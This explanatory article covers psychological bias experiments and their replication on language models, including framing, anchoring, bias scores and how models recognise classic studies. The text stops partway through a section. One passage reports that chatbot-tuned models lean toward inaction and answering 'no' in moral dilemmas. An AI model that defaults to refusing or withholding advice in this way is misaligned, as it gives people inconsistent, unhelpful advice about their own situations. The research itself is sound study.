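# Using psychological experiments to study cognitive biases in AI systems

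## Cognitive biases and how psychologists measure them

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer. It need not involve prejudice against a social group. Psychologists have studied these biases since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems. They change one irrelevant feature of a question, such as its wording or a number shown beforehand, and see whether the answers change. Researchers now give the same problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn whether they make the same errors as people. Some also use the models as stand-ins for human participants, for example in simulations of how false information spreads.

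### Heuristics, biases and standards of correctness

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the field much of its vocabulary. They argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier one. They compared this to judging distance by eye. Distant objects usually look less sharp than near ones, so blur is a fair guide to distance, but in poor visibility relying on it makes people overestimate distances. Heuristics are likewise often useful but sometimes produce biases. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, a definition that does not mention error.

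Calling a judgement biased requires a standard to compare it with, and the standard varies from bias to bias. For overconfidence, the standard is the truth. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside the range about 30 percent of the time.

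Psychologists measure the neglect of background frequencies by comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability. In one experiment, participants read personality sketches, supposedly of people picked at random from a pool of engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. Some were told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. The initial odds of an engineer were therefore 7 to 3 in one condition and 3 to 7 in the other, and the same sketch should multiply both by the same factor. After reading it, the two groups' odds should still differ by a factor of (7/3)², or 5.44, but participants gave almost the same probabilities in both conditions.

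Researchers can measure framing and anchoring, the two biases that matter most for the work on language models, by checking whether answers are consistent across two versions of a question. They need to know that the right answer should be the same for both versions, but not what it is.

### Framing: the disease problem

A framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described differently. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), university students answered brief classroom questionnaires. They imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

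| Wording | Sure option | Risky option | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving none | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The two rows offer the same pair of programmes. If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. A one-in-three chance of saving all 600 also saves 200 on average. Preferring either the sure option or the gamble is not a mistake by itself, since a reasonable person may like or dislike gambling with lives. The problem appears only when the two rows are compared, because the share of people who took the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when only the description changed.

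Separate groups matter here because a person who saw both versions might notice that they match and so answer consistently. The groups must be alike in other respects, so researchers normally assign people to versions at random. Chance still leaves some difference between the groups, but with about 150 people in each, it would seldom exceed 11 percentage points. If the groups were alike, at least half of these students would have switched from the sure option to the gamble under the other wording, though researchers can't tell from the data which ones.

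Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 lives feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people tend to prefer the sure option. For the same reason, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people tend to prefer the gamble.

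### Anchoring: the wheel of fortune

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to be drawn toward a number they saw earlier. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched the experimenter spin a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. An arbitrary 55-point difference in starting numbers therefore led to a 20-point difference in median estimates, more than a third as large. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

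They proposed that people adjust away from a starting value and stop too soon. As with the disease problem, the evidence of bias is the difference between the groups' answers, so researchers could detect the bias without knowing how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepts that answers shift in many of these experiments but disputes the standard by which those shifts count as errors. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he argues that a speaker's choice of words carries information beyond its literal content. A doctor who says that 90 percent of patients are alive five years after an operation is probably recommending it, while a doctor who says that 10 percent are dead is probably giving a warning. A patient who responds differently to these logically equivalent statements has understood what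 the doctor was hinting.

Gigerenzer applies the same reasoning to the disease problem. The risky option states both possible outcomes, but the sure option mentions the 200 people saved and omits the other 400, so readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will live. He reports that the framing effect disappeared in study after study when researchers added that 400 people would not be saved. If that holds generally, the 50-point gap largely measures how people fill in missing information, and prospect theory does not explain it. Tversky and Kahneman had acknowledged that such reversals are not necessarily irrational, because looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort.

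Gigerenzer argues more broadly that heuristics suit the settings in which people normally use them. The laws of probability and rational choice give clear answers in situations such as lotteries, where every possible outcome is known in advance. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) calls these situations small worlds. Most business and medical decisions are not like that. In those decisions, a rule that uses one or two good cues can predict better than a complicated model, because the complicated model also fits chance patterns in past data. Experimental conditions can matter as well. When Gigerenzer's group repeated the engineer and lawyer experiment and let participants draw the descriptions from a real urn, the neglect of background frequencies largely disappeared.

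This is one side of a long dispute, in which Kahneman and Tversky defended their standards. Collins notes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the critique concerned only two of the twelve biases in the 1974 article. The objection seems strongest for framing, where a speaker chooses the words. It is much weaker for the wheel of fortune, since participants could see that the number was random and gave no hint about the answer. Language models learn from text by people who use wording to hint, so a model that responds to a frame may have learned an ordinary convention of conversation.

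### Language models as experimental participants

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has written an answer. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the model's internal numbers when the prediction is poor. That text contains many human judgements, good and bad, and textbooks that describe the disease problem and its usual result. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests. Either stage might create, strengthen or remove a bias.

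The prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. In a bias experiment, it contains the problem, the answer options and perhaps a persona, which is a description of the person the model should play, such as a retired teacher with little money or a doctor at the end of a night shift. The same prompt can produce different answers because the program normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer each time, and at higher values the program picks less likely tokens more often.

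A hundred answers from one model are repeated samples from a single system, so they are not equivalent to answers from 100 people. Of the 152 students who read about lives saved, each with a different history, 72 percent preferred the sure option. If a model chooses that option in 72 of 100 runs, the figure estimates that one model's probability of choosing it. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they do not show how other models or people would answer. A researcher can also nearly eliminate the variation by lowering the temperature, which has no counterpart in a classroom of students. Personas make the answers more varied, but they all still come from the same trained system.

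In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 decision problems and asked for ten answers to each version of a problem under each setting, at a temperature of 1.0. This took 12,350 requests, but Kraishan counted the 30 problems, not the answers, as the independent observations. Only five problems concerned each bias, so a conclusion about anchoring in general rested on five cases.

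One advantage of models as participants is that the same model can answer both versions of a problem without the first affecting its answer to the second, as long as each version is given in a fresh conversation and the model has no stored memory. Researchers therefore do not need two groups, which might differ from each other.

### The bias score

To compare biases across problems with different answer scales, researchers need a common unit. Kraishan's problems come in pairs. The control version presents a decision plainly, and the treatment version adds the feature under test, such as an anchor. The model answers both on a numbered scale, and the bias score is

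s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of answer options and k is +1 or −1, depending on which way the treatment usually moves people. Dividing by n − 1, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, keeps the score between −1 and +1.

Suppose a high anchor is expected to raise estimates, so k is +1, and a model's mean answer on an 11-point scale goes from 5 in the control version to 7 in the treatment version. The score is (7 − 5)/10, or 0.2, which means the anchor moved the answer by a fifth of the scale in the same direction as it moves people's answers. With a low anchor, k is −1, so a fall from 7 to 5 also scores 0.2. A negative score means the model's answer moved in the opposite direction from people's. The formula also works for the disease problem, with the sure option counted as 1, the gamble as 2 and the lives-saved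 wording as the control. The students' mean answer rose from 1.28 to 1.78, which gives a score of 0.5.

A model that scores zero can still be inaccurate, since it could give the same wrong estimate with and without the anchor. An average score of zero can also hide bias, because a model that scores 0.3 on one problem and −0.3 on another averages zero even though the irrelevant feature affected its answers both times. Kraishan therefore also reports the size of each score without its sign. Random variation alone pushes this measure above zero. If the treatment has no effect on a model but its answers on an 11-point scale typically vary by about one point, two sets of ten answers will still differ enough to give an average size of roughly 0.04, so values that small are not evidence of bias.

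### What it means for a model to "reproduce" a bias

When researchers write that a model reproduces a human bias, they can mean three different claims. The weakest is that the model's answers show the human pattern. In the disease problem, for example, the model prefers the sure option when the options mention lives saved and the gamble when they mention deaths. A positive bias score is enough to show this pattern, but not its cause. Because the problem is so famous, the model might be repeating a published result. Kraishan states explicitly that the scores record what models do and cannot explain why.

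A stronger claim is that the model has a lasting tendency of its own. If so, the shift should also appear with new scenarios, numbers and wording, and when the model is working as an ordinary assistant with no persona in the prompt. Researchers cannot show this by repeating one well-known problem.

A model can also act out a bias on request. If it is told to answer as an impulsive shopper who always trusts the first price on the label, it may show a large anchoring effect that disappears when the persona is removed. Acting out the bias may be enough for a researcher simulating human readers, provided the shifts in the model's answers match those of real people in both size and direction. But a hospital that wants a second opinion on a diagnosis needs to know how the model behaves without a persona.

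## Classic bias experiments repeated on language models

The first experiments each covered one model or a few related ones. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing failures of large language models via human cognitive biases*, used the psychological literature to decide which faults to look for. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, and found that its code changed with the framing of the request and moved toward anchors in the prompt. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the early OpenAI model a set of textbook problems. GPT-3 matched people on many of them, but small changes to a problem could cause large errors.

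Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023, *Nature Computational Science*) gave language models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the study, larger models gave the tempting answer more often than smaller ones, until ChatGPT, which mostly gave the right one. A model can calculate the answers to these puzzles, so the result does not show how models would respond in tests of biases such as framing and anchoring.

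### How researchers build a large battery

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests of 30 biases and ran them all on 20 models under the same conditions. To choose the biases, they ranked 188 named biases by how many management publications mentioned each one. They took the top 30, replacing three that they could not test on a language model and two that duplicated others. The tests therefore cover the biases that management researchers discuss most, which may not be the ones that matter most in models.

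For each bias, the researchers wrote a control template and a treatment template with gaps to fill. In the anchoring test, a manager decides what share of a resource to allocate, choosing from eleven options between 0 and 100 percent. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, for example, 87 percent. A program draws this anchor, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fills the other gaps to suit a scenario, such as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company budgeting for a promotion. Each bias has 1,000 tests, five for each of 200 scenarios. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. The whole project cost $794 in model fees.

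Their bias score differs from the one Kraishan used. In its most common form it is

b = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions and k, either +1 or −1, sets the direction. The formula divides by the larger answer instead of the length of the scale. Answers of 5 and 7 on an 11-point scale differ by 0.29 on this measure and by 0.2 on Kraishan's. Answers of 1 and 2 differ by 0.5 on this measure and by only 0.1 on Kraishan's. Readers therefore can't compare scores from the two studies directly.

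Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists on 220 templates and filled in the blanks using word lists and arithmetic rules, without a language model. Each template produced 25 problems, and each problem came in five versions with increasing amounts of detail. They collected about 2.9 million answers.

This battery has no control versions. The researchers instead used a key to label each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and defined a model's resistance score as the share of its answers that were not biased. The score's accuracy therefore depends on the key's accuracy. In one of their examples, one surgeon has an 11 percent mortality rate and another has an 83 percent success rate. Choosing the second is a clear mistake, because the first succeeds 89 percent of the time.

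Other illustrations are less convincing. In the answer key, taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average is biased, though a person who dislikes risk could reasonably do so. In another example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears dress clothes. The keyed answer is that either could be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so Bayes' rule favours the supposedly biased answer, that the therapist is the one in dress clothes.

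### Results by bias and by model size

Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some models, usually in the human direction. The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, but scores varied widely between models. On anchoring, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and a small model, WizardLM-2 7B, scored −0.05. For two biases, the models showed a strong tendency opposite to the human one. People tend to stay with an existing arrangement, and investors tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, but the models leaned toward change in both kinds of test.

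In the study by Knipper and colleagues, between 17.8 percent (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 57.3 percent (the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family) of a model's answers were biased. Models did best on confirmation bias, the preference for evidence that fits an existing belief, and on availability bias, the tendency to overrate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind. They did worst on representativeness, the category that includes the overalls problem, so the disputed answer key may explain part of that result.

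The two batteries gave different results on how bias relates to model size. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or general ability. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models resisted bias better, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, average resistance rose from 0.43 in a model with half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 0.69 in one with 32 billion. The 72-billion version scored no higher.

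Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, suggest that such disagreements may arise because model size affects different kinds of bias in opposite ways. They took 16 questions from the psychological literature, six about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They asked each question 100 times to each of 12 models, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Within each company's models, they compared a large model with a smaller one of the same generation and with a predecessor.

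One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, a person has just received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer the same final choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, and both appeared in the same prompt, so the model could compare them. Most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second, and the researchers labelled a model that did the same "human-like". They labelled a model "rational" if it took the sure option both times. They put a model that gambled both times in a third category, "other", although its choices were also consistent.

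The table gives the number of questions on which most of a large model's answers fell into each category.

| Large model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models tended to give fewer human-like answers to preference questions and fewer rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, and the newer Claude 3 Opus gave them to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions rationally, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 model did so for five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro for all ten. Across the four model families, these trends were statistically significant, except for the increase in human-like preferences with model size.

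Bini and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two newer economic experiments, using the six models that could read charts. In the first, each model saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next ones. The values followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant (zero here), ε is random noise and ρ sets how much of the last value carries over. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10. A forecaster who treats ρ as 0.6 will say 30. People make this kind of error, expecting highs and lows to last longer than they do, and so did the smaller models. The large models' forecasts were close to correct one step ahead but showed the human error five steps ahead. Telling them the rule and its values made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

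In the second experiment, the models saw price charts for 1,000 shares and decided how much to invest in each. People's investments depend partly on how visually striking the past returns look, and this was more true of the large models than the smaller ones.

The division between preferences and beliefs fits the earlier ChatGPT result, since the bat-and-ball puzzle also has a calculable answer. However, the division is based on few questions, and the original studies may have been in the models' training data. One result from Knipper and colleagues is also evidence against it. On their prospect theory problems, which concern preferences about risk, resistance rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.41 in the smallest model to 0.63 in the largest.

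### What a battery average hides

If some biases grow with model size while others shrink, their average can stay flat. Two models can also have the same average but differ on individual biases. In the results of Knipper and colleagues, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 have almost identical average resistance to bias.

| Bias | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Representativeness | 0.72 | 0.53 |
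| Overattribution | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Average of all eight | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Overattribution means explaining behaviour by a person's character when circumstances might be responsible, as when an interviewer decides that an irritable candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. A company screening job applicants would have reason to prefer GPT-4.1, while one summarising surgical statistics might prefer o4-mini, and the average does not help either of them choose.

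A model can also have a low average bias score because it fails at the task. The smallest Llama model tested by Malberg and colleagues had low bias scores, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. The sign of each score must be ignored to stop opposite biases from cancelling, but the resulting measure counts every kind of inconsistency, and only part of that is bias. A program that picked options at random averaged about zero with the signs included and 0.54 without them. The 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41 on the unsigned measure, so all of them looked less biased than a program with no systematic tendency.

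Even an accurate average would not show which models make better decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues this on grounds close to Gigerenzer's: heuristics succeed in many circumstances, so whether to remove one should depend on how well it performs in the world. A battery made only of problems where the heuristic fails cannot measure that performance.

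### Corrective prompts

Bini and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by adding one sentence to the prompt. It asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Averaged over the 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the statistical evidence for the belief result was weaker. Asking the model to be an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

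Longer instructions worked less well. On three questions drawn from prospect theory, the researchers combined the rational-investor sentence with instructions to list the possible levels of wealth, assign each a utility, weight the utilities by probability and add up the results. This did not reduce the biases. When they tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20.

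The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. Alternatively, a detailed description of how people choose may have made the models more likely to choose that way, despite the instruction. Testing the models with an unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations, since it should do similar harm only if overload is the cause.

The five levels of prompt detail used by Knipper and colleagues also had mixed effects. Average resistance to bias rose from 0.61 with the barest prompts to 0.66 with the two most detailed kinds. Resistance to availability bias rose most, from 0.72 to 0.87, when the prompt broke the task into parts and described a good answer with words such as "objective" and "accurate". The same prompts lowered resistance to overattribution from 0.67 to 0.55, which a developer who checked only the average would miss.

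### One change of wording across 82 models

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested one framing effect on 82 models from 11 families. They asked each model to imagine a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. In the first wording, the model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half of people chose B. In the second wording, those who chose B would die if more than half chose A, and everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The two wordings describe the same rules except in an exact tie, and under both, anyone who chooses A is always safe.

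Each model answered each wording 20 times, in separate sessions. Models chose B in 4.3 percent of answers to the first wording and 68.8 percent of answers to the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. Claude models never chose B under the first wording and never chose A under the second, though they gave no valid choice in more than a quarter of their answers. The share of B answers changed least for the three DeepSeek models, from 25 to 35 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

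The 1,640 answers to each wording are not independent, because the temperature was 0.1 and each model's 20 answers were mostly near-copies. The study's significance tests therefore overstate the certainty of its results, but a shift of 64.5 points in the same direction across model families is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The meaning of the shift is less certain. The first wording omits that everyone survives if B wins, and the second omits that A is always safe. A reader can work out both facts, but each wording draws attention to only one. Gigerenzer made the same criticism of the disease problem. Stating both facts in both wordings would show how much of the effect depends on the omissions. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show whether models are more sensitive to this wording than people are.

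In an exploratory analysis, the increase was smaller in answers that included visible reasoning. Models chose B in 0.3 percent of these answers under the first wording and 25 percent under the second, compared with 5 and 81 percent of answers without visible reasoning. Wang and Zhang did not switch reasoning on and off within the same model for this comparison, so other differences between the models might explain the result.

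### Moral advice compared with people's judgements

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people the same moral dilemmas to learn whether the models were more biased. They studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing.

Their first study compared four models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 problems, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Nine problems set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Compared with people, the models gave more altruistic answers to the first kind of problem and favoured inaction more strongly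 in the moral dilemmas.

If the question is always "Do you act?", a preference for inaction and a habit of answering "no" produce the same answer. The second study, with 474 people, therefore reversed some of the questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether you leave the call to help, and in the other, whether you stay on it. Someone who prefers to stay answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Someone who answers "no" to both has given opposite advice about the same situation.

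Cheung and colleagues use the term "yes-no bias" for a change in a model's advice that depends on whether "yes" or "no" stands for a given action. For example, a model might recommend leaving in 30 percent of answers when "yes" means leaving, and in 60 percent when "no" means leaving. The 30-point difference comes only from the form of the question. Most of the models showed this bias, and people did not. In an earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the exception.

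The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the form of the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People chose to help others about half the time, whether helping meant taking action or carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that benefits many people. The models also chose to help about half the time when it meant taking action, but did so 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

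The yes-no bias is more clearly an error than the strong preference for inaction, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question asks about leaving or staying. The preference for inaction could be a moral position, since some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The last study compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to look for the source of both biases. The version tuned as a chatbot showed them, but the pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments.

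Even smaller details of presentation can affect these comparisons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, obtained with a single format, did not hold up. Bias experiments that compare control and treatment versions therefore need a baseline showing how much the answers change when researchers alter only a trivial detail such as a label.

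### Medical recommendations compared with doctors'

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested medical advice for ten biases. For each bias, it used a short clinical case written in two versions that should lead to the same recommendation. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered both versions of every case as 500 imaginary clinicians of varying specialty, experience, gender and location. GPT-4 showed a clear bias in nine of the ten cases.

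| Bias | What changed in the case | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Survival or death statistics for lung cancer surgery | Recommended surgery: 75% or 12% |
| Primacy | Opening with coughing up blood or with a history of lung disease | Listed a blood clot in the lung: 100% or 26% |
| Hindsight | Patient later died or recovered | Called the same treatment inappropriate: 85% or 0% |
| Base-rate neglect | How common the infection was | Correctly allowed for false positives: 94% or 93% |

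GPT-4's framing gap was 63 points, compared with 34 points in earlier studies of doctors given a similar case. Wang and Redelmeier report that the model's biases were generally larger than those of practising clinicians. Base-rate neglect was the exception. Doctors often misjudge what a positive test means when a disease is rare, but GPT-4 almost always took the disease's rarity into account. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that large models do well on belief questions whose answers can be calculated.

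The comparison with doctors is looser than the one Cheung and colleagues made, because the doctors had answered somewhat different cases, in other studies and at other times. The 500 clinicians were personas given to one model rather than independent participants, and their characteristics barely affected the size of the biases.

A second model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, did not show the framing effect in the surgery case. In a case about giving in to pressure, it became less likely to order a test when the test was requested, whereas people usually become more likely to order it. Hospitals could not have predicted one model's errors from the other's, or from the research on doctors.

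Later clinical work has moved to questions with known answers, which let researchers measure how much a misleading prompt lowers accuracy, as well as whether it changes the answer. RSNA News' *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a study that put biased prompts into questions modelled on radiology board examinations.

### Product choices and the reasons behind them

Models and people can make the same choice for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* by giving shopping decisions to 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each problem offered a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Before the choice, a cue presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or as practical, such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason.

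They worked from a theory of human choice in which a buyer values each product as

u = α_Q q − α_P p

where q is quality, p is price, and the two α terms are the attention that each receives. Suppose a fancy jar of jam scores 20 points higher on quality and costs $4 more. The buyer chooses it if α_Q/α_P is above 0.2, meaning that each extra point of quality is worth more than 20 cents. According to the theory, calling the jam a treat makes the buyer attend more to quality and less to price. If that raises the ratio from 0.15 to 0.25, the choice switches to the fancy jar.

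Every model made the predicted switch. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the better product after a cue about pleasure as after a practical one. But a cue could also produce this result by adding a fixed preference for expensive products, without changing how much price or quality affects the choice. To separate the two explanations, the researchers raised the price of the better product in ten steps, up to double, and separately varied the quality of its description. If the theory describes the models, a cue about pleasure should make their choices respond less to price and more to quality.

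They could measure this in ten of the models, with five kinds of cue each. Both responses changed as predicted in 26 percent of the 50 combinations, close to the 25 percent expected by chance if each response had been equally likely to go either way. In 62 percent, only one changed as predicted, and in 12 percent both went the wrong way. All of the models preferred lower prices and higher quality under every kind of cue, so they were not choosing haphazardly. The cues changed what the models bought without reliably changing how they weighed price against quality.

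Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people reach these choices by different mechanisms. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because they took its predictions from earlier research and did not give human participants the same questions. If the mechanisms do differ, a model used as a simulated shopper could correctly predict that people will buy a more expensive jam as a treat, but be wrong about how many would stop buying it after a price rise.

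Some of the switching is reasonable, because a person who describes a purchase as a treat has given a reason to recommend the better product. The cleanest test varied whether the buyer paid with a gift card or from a bank account. The buyer kept any unspent money in both cases, so the payment method should not affect which product is worth having. This cue had the smallest effect, but it still raised the rate of choosing the better product by 36 percent, compared with 248 percent for the treat cue.

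Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the cues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen 3 family, the two largest models were less sensitive than the two smallest. The commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model.

### How old the tested models are

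Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. The table gives the approximate age of the newest models in each study at the end of 2026.

| Study | Newest models tested | Age | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Redelmeier | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro | About 3 years | Earlier studies of doctors |
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 | 2.5 years | Most common answers in earlier studies |
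| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 | Over 2 years | 285, 474 and 491 people |
| Malberg and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 | About 2 years | None |
| Knipper and colleagues | o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Over 1.5 years | None |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Under 1 year | Earlier studies of consumers |
| Wang and Zhang | 82 models, listed only by family | Not stated | None |

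The results on belief questions probably go out of date fastest. Google's large model went from two rational answers out of ten to all ten in one generation, so a current model's failures on such questions are unlikely to resemble those of 2023. Sensitivity to wording and context has lasted longer. Sun and colleagues found it in every model they tested in 2026. Of the studies covered here, only those by Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same questions, and the models they tested are more than two years old.

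## Testing whether models recognise the experiment

A model that gives the usual human answers to a famous problem may be recalling the published result, imitating a typical participant, or showing a lasting tendency of its own. To tell these apart, researchers change the content of the problem or hide the purpose of the test. Recall should fail on new content, imitation should weaken when the model can't tell what the test is for, and a lasting tendency should persist through both changes.

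Training text can also make a model look less biased than it is, because textbooks explain the errors as well as report them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. Those models may reason better, or they may have learned the answers to these questions.

### How often models recognise a study

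*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models without internet access the materials of published experiments and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. How close a model's guess was to the real title did not correlate significantly with how well its answers matched people's. But these experiments mostly concern everyday reasoning and are probably less famous than the disease problem. A model could also know a result without remembering the paper's title.

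Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, made a similar check on two classic studies. They scored the probability that the model's answers and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The first study found that people call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. DeepSeek V3.2 identified this study in every run and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in only 5 percent, yet both scored above 0.99. The second study used the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. DeepSeek identified it in 95 percent of runs and gpt-oss in 65 percent, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.35 respectively.

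In these cases, recognising a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. That is evidence against simple recall, though a model that can't name a study may still have learned its pattern of answers.

### Naming or hiding the experiment

Asking a model to identify a study shows what it can recall, but not whether recall shaped its answers. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by changing the prompt. In the named condition of Bose's set of experiments, PsyAgentBench, the prompt tells the model that it is taking part in, for example, a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the hidden condition, the prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise and uses no psychological vocabulary.

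Each task also came in a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. For example, strings of symbols replaced the lines in the conformity task, and a fictional logistics failure replaced the disease. The model had no persona, a one-sentence persona describing someone warm and cooperative, or one describing someone sceptical and independent-minded. These choices make 12 combinations, and Bose ran each 20 times with 8 to 12 questions. The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven tasks, and Bose's main results come from five of those tasks.

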